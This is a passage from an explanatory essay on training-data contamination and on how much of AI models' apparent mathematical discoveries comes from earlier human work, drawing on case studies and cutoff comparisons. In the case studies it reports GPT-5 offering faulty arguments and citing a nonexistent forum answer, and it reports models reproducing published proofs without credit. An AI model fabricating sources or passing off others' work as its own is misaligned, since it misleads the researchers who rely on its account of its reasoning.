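Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal". Developers now commonly use far more text, and the additional clean text weakens the effect. Twelve copies gave the smaller model an advantage of 18 percentage points when it trained on twice the standard amount of text, but no measurable advantage at 15 times the standard amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-weight model and 210 billion tokens. Four copies added about one percentage point, and 144 copies added 19.

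Models also forget text from earlier in training. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of benchmark questions to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. After they continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In the Hubble experiments, models exposed to the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while models exposed only in the last quarter memorized more than those exposed throughout. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that late exposure had a larger effect than early exposure, but in their experiment, exposure spread evenly through training had the largest effect.

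A recent paper can appear early in training because developers commonly shuffle pretraining text. The model might be trained on the April preprint near the start of pretraining and then on trillions of other tokens. Post-training follows pretraining, so a practice problem based on the April theorem and used there would leave little later training to erase it. But post-training on other material can weaken what a model memorized earlier. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions.

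### Estimating the inflation by spiking

A developer that suspects contamination usually doesn't know what its model would have scored without it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately contaminate a few test questions in order to estimate the effect on the others. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside some test questions and decides at random how many copies of each to put in the training data. Some get none.
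2. After training, it computes a memorization score for each of these questions. A simple score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the question's tokens.
3. The developer knows which questions it inserted, so it can fit a curve that converts a score into a probability of contamination.
4. It applies the curve to the rest of the test, where it does not know which questions the model saw.
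5. It recalculates the test result, giving less weight to questions that the model probably saw.

The random choice in the first step matters because questions that leak naturally may be easier or better known than the rest, and anyone comparing the two groups would then mistake the effects of those differences for memorization.

Let *c* be the estimated probability that a question is contaminated, and let *y* be 1 if the model answered it correctly and 0 otherwise. The simplest correction averages *y* over all questions, weighting each by 1 − *c*. A more elaborate correction scores each question as *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *y*, where *q* is the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. The developer can estimate *q* from another model's confidence on the same question. Under this correction, a correct answer with *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.4 counts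 as 0.46 instead of 1.

Wei, Li and colleagues tested these corrections on the Hubble models, which come in pairs, one trained with the inserted questions and a clean one trained without them. A correction should recover the clean model's score. In simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, the uncorrected score was off by 13.1 percentage points when contamination was heavy (64 or 256 copies). The more elaborate correction reduced the error to 1.8 points. For the simpler correction, ten deliberately inserted questions were enough to fit the curve.

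With one copy of each contaminated question, the uncorrected score was off by only 1.8 points, and the elaborate correction increased the error to 2.3. One copy barely changed the memorization scores, so the method could not distinguish contaminated questions from clean ones. Correction also worked less well when the contaminated questions were the hardest ones, where the elaborate correction reduced the error from 29.2 points to 15.4. The simulations covered only exact copies.

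Spiking cannot correct a single result such as the October model's proof, because the formula requires *q*, the probability that the model would have succeeded without exposure, which is what people want to find out. Random insertion could, however, replace the invented 60% with a measurement. A developer with 100 unpublished proofs could choose 50 at random, add one copy of each to the training data, and later ask the model to prove all 100 theorems. The difference in success between the two groups would show how much one copy of a proof helps that model.

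### One proof among trillions of words

The April proof may occur once in a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens. Word-for-word recall after one encounter is rare, at least in smaller models. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) inserted sequences once and measured how much of them the models could reproduce. It concluded that models with fewer than 6.9 billion weights are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once under normal pretraining conditions. According to *Position* (2026), many apparent cases are reconstructions of templates or common patterns. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) found a similar result in models that forecast time series. After one exposure, one of ten planted sequences stood out in one model and none did in another, but with samples this small the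 true rates could be as high as 45% and 31%.

A model may need to see a paper's bibliographic details many times before it can recall them. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for the number of times those details occur in training data. Recall began to replace guessing at about 90 citations and became nearly word-for-word at about 1,200. A preprint posted two months before the training cutoff would have few citations.

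There is little direct evidence from frontier models. *PaperScorer* (2026) gave such models the titles of papers, asked them to continue with the abstracts, and found no recall. The average overlap with the real abstracts was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost any English abstract on the right topic would overlap more than that, so the models probably declined to write one. The result is therefore weak evidence about what they had retained.

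A proof is also much longer than a multiple-choice answer. If a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it would reproduce a 400-token solution without an error only about 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer solutions were harder to recall, except when heavily contaminated models generated text with little randomness. One copy of the MATH test set in the training data made its solutions measurably more probable, but the models solved hardly any more problems until the number of copies rose well above ten. A detectable trace of a text in a model's weights is therefore weak evidence that the text helped the model solve a problem.

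These results may not hold for the largest models. One copy in ten trillion tokens is 20 times more dilute than one copy in the larger Hubble corpus, which should weaken its effect. But larger models memorize more from fewer copies, and the largest models in these pretraining experiments had 8 billion weights. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references and found that accuracy rose with model size and with the amount of literature on the topic. These experiments do not show whether size or dilution has the larger effect when a frontier model is trained on a new theorem.

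A capable model might also need only the idea. Suppose the October model can easily finish the proof once it tries the right auxiliary function, and one copy of the April preprint in its training data raises the chance that it does so from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100. In 200 attempts, its chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 87%. The preprint would probably account for the success, even though the model could not recite a line of it and almost every attempt would fail. Nobody has shown that one copy has an effect this large, but experiments with models too weak to finish the proof could not have detected it.

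The training data may also contain the April proof more than once, especially since, as Spiesberger and colleagues point out, developers now often use language models to rewrite training data in bulk. If the proof appears only once in pretraining, a figure well below 60% is more plausible for a model that could not otherwise prove the theorem. If the developer turned the proof into a practice problem and trained on it repeatedly, 60% could be too low.

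## Apparent discoveries that had human precursors

Five widely discussed AI successes from February 2025 to January 2026 had human precursors, meaning earlier human work that contained the solution or its decisive idea. The systems deserve very different amounts of credit, because in some cases the system clearly had access to the earlier work, and in one it may never have encountered it.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

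Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language models that propose, assess and rank hypotheses. In February 2025, the BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* credited it with solving in two days a problem that had taken José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London a decade.

The problem was how cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands) spread across bacterial species. These pieces of DNA can carry genes for antibiotic resistance and occur in more than 200 bacterial species, according to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. A cf-PICI can build the head of a virus particle but not the tail, and without a tail the particle cannot infect anything. Penadés's team had found in the laboratory that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.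 Before publishing this, the team gave the problem to the co-scientist, and its top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer.

Much of the answer was already in a paper the team had published in 2023, on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The overlap became known through a New Scientist article, which a reader quoted under Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days*. According to the article, the system had received the 2023 paper. Accounts of its other inputs differ. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, mentions only the research question, an introduction and a reference list, while Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could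 enhance research, say Imperial researchers* adds web search, databases and private documents that people submitted by hand.

The 2023 paper did not contain the whole answer. The researchers then believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it can also pick up loose tails outside cells. New Scientist suggested that the co-scientist may have missed this supposed restriction, which had held the researchers back.

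The system could hardly have recalled the new finding, which the team was withholding because of a pending patent. It adapted the 2023 result by dropping one assumption, a short step that specialists had not taken when they wrote the paper. The BBC's comparison of two days with ten years is misleading, because the team's decade included the experiments that proved the mechanism, while the co-scientist ran none. It did rank the right hypothesis first, and some of its other suggestions opened new lines of work in the team's laboratories.

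### GPT-5 Pro's bound in convex optimization

When the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro on a problem on 20 August 2025, the best answer was already online, whereas the answer to the co-scientist's question was unpublished. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) presents the test as a rediscovery in which the model got about halfway from an old theorem to a newer one.

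The theorem is about gradient descent, which minimizes a function *f* by repeatedly stepping downhill: xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ), where η is the step size. If *f* is convex and its slope changes at a rate of at most *L*, the method converges for step sizes below 2/L. A March 2025 paper examined when each step is guaranteed to lower *f* by no more than the step before it. Its first version proved that this holds for η up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L. In a second version, the human researchers closed the gap by proving that it holds for every step size up to 1.75/L.

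Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds it returned a correct proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. Let Dₖ be the drop in *f* at step *k*, and let Δ be the change in the gradient between that step and the next. The model bounded Dₖ from below and Dₖ₊₁ from above with standard inequalities, and subtracted to get

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η) × ‖Δ‖².

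The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the drops never grow.

Bubeck knew about the overlap from the start, because he had chosen the paper for its two versions. He considered it too recent to be in the training data, but the first version had been public for about five months, so its date alone does not rule out post-training. The proof is better evidence that GPT-5 Pro had not learned the second version. A model that had learned it should have answered 1.75/L, and the human proof weights several inequalities in a clever way that GPT-5 Pro's proof does not. Bubeck also checked the reasoning traces and found no web search.

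GPT-5 Pro therefore probably did not copy the better result, but it had help from the first version, which contained the question, a method to extend and the upper limit of 1.75/L, and from Bubeck, who knew that an improvement existed when he asked for one. However, this was the first paper Bubeck tried, so the result is not the best of many attempts. He estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

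Bubeck also reports that OpenAI's internal models later derived the full 1.75/L bound without seeing the first version. This result is mathematically stronger, but it is weaker evidence that the models derived the proof themselves, because the human proof was public and he gives no training dates for those models.

### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. He said all of them had been open for decades. His colleague Mark Sellke had more carefully described the ten only as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

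Other mathematicians had already published solutions to all ten problems. Christian Pommerenke, for example, settled Problem 1043 in a 1961 paper. His solution was a brief comment between two theorems, and it relied on an earlier paper in German. The official review of the 1961 paper does not mention the comment. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

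Bubeck and colleagues explain that the researchers had told GPT-5 to search for published solutions, and that it supplied generally accurate references. The model's exposure to those solutions was deliberate, and a person then described a search result as a proof. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own, which is a fair criticism of the announcement but not of what the model did.

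GPT-5 deserves credit for a difficult search. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query from a screenshot of the problem's web page. The 1984 paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his question, so a search for the wording of the problem would probably have missed it. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the short argument that connects the two.

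### What "open" means in a list of problems

The October announcement went wrong partly because "open" sounds as if it means that nobody has solved the problem. On Bloom's website, it means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. Bubeck and colleagues define it slightly more generously, as meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

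Erdős's questions and their answers are scattered across many papers. Some answers are hard to find because they use another field's vocabulary, and others because nobody noticed that they were answers. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős himself had published with Donald Newman. Titles can also be unhelpful. Mehtaab Sawhney, who worked with Sellke on the GPT-5 searches, had spent time on Problem 490 as a graduate student before finding the solution in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős".

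Bloom expected some of this. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern mathematics would clear away the more obscure questions and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. A list like this is a sensible research tool, but it is a poor test of AI because the problems a model answers first may be ones somebody has already answered.

Bloom, Terence Tao and others now report failed literature searches on the site, including searches by AI models. Each failed search makes it less likely that an earlier solution exists, but no search can rule one out, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* notes.

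### Aletheia's 700 problems

The 700 questions that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia attempted in December 2025 came from Bloom's list. Unlike OpenAI's October post, the team's January 2026 report separated new solutions from old ones and published the failures. Feng and colleagues describe how the 700 problems shrank to a handful of new results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
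| Answers that the agent's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that humans could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Of these 13, apparently new | 4 |
| Of these 13, already in the literature | 9 |

For five of the nine answers with precursors, Aletheia found the solution in the published literature. The other four appeared to be rediscoveries, and the team checked their logs for copying.

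One of those four was Problem 397. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, used with Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, later found the same one. People then noticed that the problem closely resembled a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. The matching answers therefore don't confirm that each system worked out the counterexample itself, since both could have learned the trick from the same contest solution. They could also have found it separately, because it is elementary.

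The literature checks that reduced the count of new solutions to four continued after publication. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives five new solutions and eight old ones, apparently from an earlier version of the report. Feng and colleagues describe their current figures as an upper bound on novelty, because humans may also have found the remaining four solutions but considered them too minor to publish.

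The team acknowledges that the credit left for Aletheia is modest. None of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and one follows immediately from existing results. The best is the solution to Problem 1051, in which the team saw no direct inspiration from an earlier human argument. That solution later led to a more general theorem and a research paper, which humans wrote with further help from Aletheia.

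### Unconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues consider Problem 1089 a very likely case of the "subconscious plagiarism" they warned about, in which a model reproduces something from its training without crediting it. The problem is to determine how many points in *d*-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them, and whether that number divided by dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as *d* grows. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that it was Erdős's question. Aletheia's log contains no reference to that paper but many to its 1983 sequel.

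The suspicion is reasonable, but the log is also consistent with Aletheia deriving the result from the 1983 theorem without having seen the 1981 remark. That theorem, from the sequel Aletheia cited, gives an upper bound on the number of points. The matching lower bound can be proved in a few lines by using all strings of 0s and 1s of length *d* + 1 that contain exactly *n* − 1 ones. Dividing either bound by dⁿ⁻¹ gives 1/(*n* − 1)! in the limit.

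A case in Bubeck and colleagues' paper is harder to explain away. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about codes, which here are sets of binary strings that satisfy certain parity checks. Each string represents a network on *n* points, and the code must exclude every clique, a network in which all the points of some group are joined to each other. They wanted to know the smallest number of checks that achieves this. GPT-5 first gave an answer of about *n*, supported it with several faulty arguments, and cited a nonexistent forum answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is enough.

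The researchers soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with a proof identical to GPT-5's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

The false starts were poor evidence that the model had derived the argument itself, even though they looked like reasoning through a problem. Asking a second session for the source takes almost no effort, and it worked in this case. It would not help with a model that had retained the argument but not its author. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) records that referees in First Proof's second round had the same concern.

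Another Google model proved a stronger version of Problem 75 by essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper. Feng and colleagues had difficulty telling, even from detailed logs, whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it.

### Erdős problem 281 and Rogers' theorem

Of the five cases, Problem 281 is the strongest evidence that a model solved a problem independently. In January 2026, Neel Somani obtained a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

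Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in 1980. It starts with an infinite list of whole numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and so on, and a remainder chosen for each one. Choosing remainder 1 for the number 3, for example, covers 1, 4, 7 and every third number after that. Erdős and Graham asked whether, if every choice of remainders covers almost all the integers, there is always some finite part of the list that covers, say, 99.9% of the integers, whatever remainders one chooses.

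The answer is yes, and anyone who knew two older theorems could have proved it briefly decades earlier. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, states the less familiar one, due to Rogers. Rogers' theorem implies that the chosen progressions cover the smallest share of the integers when every remainder is 0. Only that case needs checking, and a 1936 theorem of Harold Davenport and Paul Erdős settles it. By their theorem, if the multiples of all the numbers in the list cover almost all integers, then the multiples of the first *k* numbers cover a share as close to 1 as one likes when *k* is large enough.

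KoishiChan, a contributor to Bloom's site, noticed the connection to Rogers' theorem shortly after the AI solution appeared. Rogers never published the theorem, but it appeared in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth, who credited it to a private communication. Tao had not known of it, and wrote in a blog post on 19 January 2026 that he could find only three later citations and no copy of the result online. Erdős also seems to have been unaware of the theorem, or to have forgotten it, when he posed the problem.

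GPT-5.2 Pro's proof instead used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run average behaviour of systems that change over time. Tao judged it "rather different" from the earlier proof, but said that earlier proofs might have influenced it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the results that proofs cite and found AI proofs nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. A model's proof might therefore differ from a human proof even if the model had learned something from it, which makes the difference weaker evidence that the model worked independently.

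But the likely exposure was also small here, because the key theorem was in an obscure book and there is no sign that anyone had combined it with the 1936 result to answer the question. GPT-5.2 Pro probably derived its proof itself or adapted it from work on other problems. It still deserves credit for the method, though not for being first to make the answer provable. The precursor has also been useful, since Tao's post led Kucheriaviy to work out which other number systems Rogers' theorem holds in.

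### Uncredited ideas in new theorems

The proof of a new result can also depend on a decisive step that is old. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra. It said at first that there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but several mathematicians objected.

One of the results improved the best general estimate of how densely spheres can fill spaces of very high dimension. Stephen Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, praised the result but complained that its first supposed innovation was already in a 2016 paper he had co-authored. The step applies the Mellin transform, a standard integral transform, to a family of functions used to bound sphere packings. Miller found the paper as the first hit in a Google search, and he argued from the similarity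 between the passages that OpenAI must have trained its models on it. The paper has been online for ten years and was probably in the training data, but that does not establish that the model took the step from it.

Francesco Fournier-Facio made a similar complaint about Astra's construction of the first non-sofic group, a group that simpler, finite objects cannot approximate in a certain way. The key step in the construction combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in OpenAI's paper, but he criticized the company's publicity for ignoring them. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the argument creative. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement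 and promised small updates to its paper.

### Human mathematicians also build on what they have read

One might object that this holds AI to an unfair standard. Nobody tests mathematicians for contamination, though they read constantly, borrow methods from one another, and sometimes reinvent a theorem they heard in a talk and forgot.

The objection is largely right about credit. Combining ideas from two papers to prove a new theorem is good mathematics, whoever does it. Guruswami and Gopalan also rediscovered half of Alon's result, and nobody holds it against them.

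But there is good reason to treat the human and the model differently in that rediscovery. A mathematician has read only a tiny fraction of the literature and is expected to cite whatever helped. If a mathematician's proof resembles an obscure paper without citing it, readers can reasonably assume that the mathematician did not know the paper. A commenter quoted by Slashdot (2026) points out that this assumption fails for ChatGPT, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work. In terms of the worked example at the start, the probability of exposure is low for the human and may be close to 1 for the model.

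More importantly, human precursors affect predictions about whether a model that solved one problem will solve others, including those that nobody has solved. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of Aletheia's 700 problems had solutions in print. Aletheia would then have answered 9 of those 50, or 18%, but only 4 of the other 650, or 0.6%. Someone who knew only that it had answered 13 of 700 "open" problems, or 1.9%, would overestimate its success rate on truly unsolved problems by a factor of three and underestimate its usefulness to a mathematician whose problem has a forgotten solution.

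Most research problems seem to resemble something already published, so a model that adapts published work well should succeed on many of them. This makes adaptation better evidence than recall of how a model will perform on new problems. How much better depends on how far the new problem is from anything published. Adapting the 2023 paper on phage tails required dropping one assumption, and success at that is weak evidence that a model could answer a question for which no such paper exists.

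Solutions that use new methods are more informative. In 2026, an amateur named Price used a single prompt to get such a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro to a 60-year-old Erdős problem that well-known mathematicians had failed to solve. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the method appears to be totally new for problems of this kind. Such judgements call for some caution, because Tao had called Problem 281 the clearest case so far, and a precursor was later found in a 1966 book.

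## Comparing performance before and after the training cutoff

If exposure to human solutions explains a model's successes, the model should do better on problems whose solutions appeared before its training cutoff than on equally hard problems that people solved later. Testing this requires a set of problems with known solution dates, a stated cutoff and the model's answers, so it works even when the developer discloses nothing else about the training data.

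Let *B* be the share of the earlier problems that the model solves, and *A* the share of the later ones. The simplest estimate of how much exposure helped is *B* − *A*. Suppose the October model, with its June cutoff, attempts 100 problems that people solved in the spring and 100 that people solved in the autumn. If it solves 60 of the spring problems and 40 of the autumn ones, *B* − *A* is 20 percentage points, but the spring problems may have been easier.

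A second model with a different cutoff can help separate the two explanations. Suppose an older model's training data ended the previous December, before anyone had published any of the 200 solutions.

| Model | Spring problems | Autumn problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October model (June cutoff) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Older model (December cutoff) | 42% | 30% | 12 points |

The older model also did better on the spring problems, and exposure cannot be the reason. Subtracting its 12-point gap from the October model's 20-point gap gives the *difference-in-differences*: (60 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 8 points. By this estimate, exposure accounts for 8 of the October model's 20 points, and easier problems account for the other 12.

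This calculation assumes that, without exposure, both models' solve rates would have been higher on the spring problems by the same number of points. That assumption fails if the older model is too weak to solve anything in either period, because its difference is then zero however much the difficulty changed. The estimate is also noisier than the simple difference, since it combines four measured rates instead of two. If all outcomes are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 34 for the simple 20-point difference and from about −11 to 27 for the 8-point estimate. Distinguishing 8 points from zero would take more than 500 problems in each group.

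### The early GPT models

*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, was the first large comparison of this kind. It used programming problems published on the website Codeforces from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles published on Project Euler from 2001 to 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a cutoff of September 2021, so neither could serve as a control for the other. The team instead compared widely copied problems with rarely copied ones, counting how often each was mentioned in public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If exposure helps, the models should do better on the widely copied problems, but only among those published before the cutoff.

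For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of success were 4.5% higher on Codeforces and 47.8% higher on Project Euler for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions. For later problems, neither GPT model showed a statistically significant association between mentions and success. The analysis accounted for the websites' own difficulty ratings, and the mix of ratings and topics did not change detectably at the cutoff.

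No model solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems published after September 2021. This looks like the strongest evidence of contamination, but it also made the popularity test uninformative for these problems, because a model that solves nothing cannot do better on popular problems than on obscure ones. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have affected both exposure and success.

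These models seem to have relied heavily on their training data. In an informal test from March 2023, which the team cites, GPT-4 solved ten of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Newer models solve many problems that could not have been in their training data, and comparisons of their performance before and after their cutoffs have given much less consistent results.

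### Easier problems or familiar ones

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues introduced ProofBench, a set of 145 problems from six mathematics contests held between 2022 and 2025. Experts graded one proof per problem from each of three models on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Mean score before (problems) | Mean score after (problems) | Gap |
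|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 June 2024 | 3.02 (92) | 2.59 (53) | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 January 2025 | 2.73 (116) | 1.72 (29) | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1 July 2024 | 1.95 (98) | 1.55 (47) | 0.40 |

Gemini scored 1.01 points higher on the earlier problems, out of a possible 7. The team describes this as a 14.4% improvement, which is the gap as a share of the maximum score, but it is 59% of Gemini's score on the later problems. Only 29 problems came after its cutoff, however. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on this scale, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 2 points.

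The two groups also contain different contests. The models scored highest on the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. It supplied 36 of Gemini's earlier problems and none of its later ones, because the data include no 2025 Putnam. Without the Putnam, Gemini's gap falls from 1.01 to 0.80. Much of the rest comes from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, where Gemini's mean score fell from 3.12 to 1.00 while o3's rose from 3.71 to 5.17. Excluding that contest too would reduce Gemini's gap to 0.45. There is no good reason to exclude it, but the change shows how much the result depends on six problems from 2025.

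The published scores also allow a rough difference-in-differences comparison. The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took place after the training cutoffs of o3 and DeepSeek but before Gemini's, and the 2025 contest took place after all three. From 2024 to 2025, the mean scores of Gemini and DeepSeek each fell by 0.5, and o3's fell by 1.0. Gemini was the only one of the three that should have had the 2024 problems in its pretraining data, yet its score fell no more than the others'.

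The December 2024 Putnam also falls between the cutoffs, although only weeks before Gemini's. All three models could have seen the 2022 and 2023 Putnam problems. Compared with those years, Gemini's 2024 score hardly changed, o3's fell by about 0.3 points and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.8. The estimated benefit of exposure is therefore +0.3 points with o3 as the control and −0.8 with DeepSeek. Six Olympiad problems and twelve Putnam problems are too few to determine whether exposure raised Gemini's scores, but the results show no consistent benefit.

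Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues suggest relying mainly on the 29 problems from 2025, which postdate all three cutoffs. This avoids most of the exposure, but Wei, Li and colleagues point out in their work on correcting benchmark scores that dropping suspect questions biases the result if those questions were harder or easier than the rest. Here, dropping the other problems removes the whole Putnam, so scores on the 2025 problems understate how well the models do on the full mix of contests.

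Another approach is to rate difficulty in advance and compare only problems with the same rating. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents that try to rediscover the findings of published machine-learning papers. An agent receives a paper's research question but not its method or conclusion, and must design and run its own experiments. The agent's F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of its claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's findings that it recovered. Without using the agents' results, the team rated each of 30 tasks on how many stages it involves, how carefully the agent must control for other causes, and how complex the analysis is.

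| Model | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5 averaged about 44 on tasks from before its training cutoff and 30 on later ones, but this gap overstates any effect of exposure because six of the seven easy tasks came before the cutoff. If both periods had the same mix of difficulties, the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 7, and all of the remaining gap would come from the medium tasks. For o4-mini, the same adjustment reduces a 2-point gap to almost nothing.

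Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents had no consistent advantage on earlier tasks, but say this does not prove that exposure had no effect. Scores varied so much between tasks that a rough 95% interval for GPT-5's adjusted gap runs from −7 to 20 points. The agents also had to produce evidence by running code, which limited what they could gain from remembering a paper's conclusion.

### Questions on which exposure helps

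Exposure should help most when the answer is a single fact that the model could have read. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, some of which had known outcomes before a model's cutoff. Every model with enough of these questions was more accurate on them than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed when the comparison was limited to 94 clean questions out of 208. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

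The wording of questions about research mathematics seems to matter a great deal. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions about theorems in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. Each question has one correct answer and takes at least five steps of reasoning. Eight models from four developers scored, on average, 2.19 percentage points better on questions about papers from after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78).

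That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent even though all eight models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, every model would score higher on them, which could hide a small benefit from exposure. The study includes two models from each developer with different cutoffs, so a difference-in-differences analysis of its data could remove such a trend.

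The same papers gave the opposite result when the team removed terms from the abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. On 400 of the papers, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after their cutoffs. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models did 3.5 to 5.3 points worse. Earlier researchers had also found a clear drop after the cutoff on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. That drop disappeared when Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the problems without changing the solutions.

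Scores can therefore stay flat across the cutoff even if the papers were in the training data, because the models may not have connected the rewritten questions with those papers. In that case the scores on those questions are not inflated, but they are little evidence about other questions. A request to prove the April theorem resembles both kinds of question. It probably repeats the preprint's wording, as the blanks do, but it requires a long argument, as the rewritten questions do.

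Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, also found almost no drop in performance on later papers and concluded that this "conclusively rules out widespread rote memorization". Their method turns a theorem into a template and fills in specific values, so even a model that had memorized the paper would usually not have seen the particular answer (2¹⁸⁰ × 180! in one problem).

The team also put the theorem, the definitions and relevant excerpts from the source paper in the prompt, and scores barely rose. Training on a paper should help even less than having this material in the prompt, so the cutoff comparison was unlikely to find a gap whether or not the models had trained on the papers. Two other choices made a gap harder to find. The team discarded problems that all of its screening models solved, which would remove any that exposure had made easy for all of them. It also used December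 2025 as the cutoff for every model, although Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a later model than the Gemini 3 Pro in the test. Many of the papers counted as pre-cutoff appeared too late for a model with a January 2025 cutoff to have trained on them.

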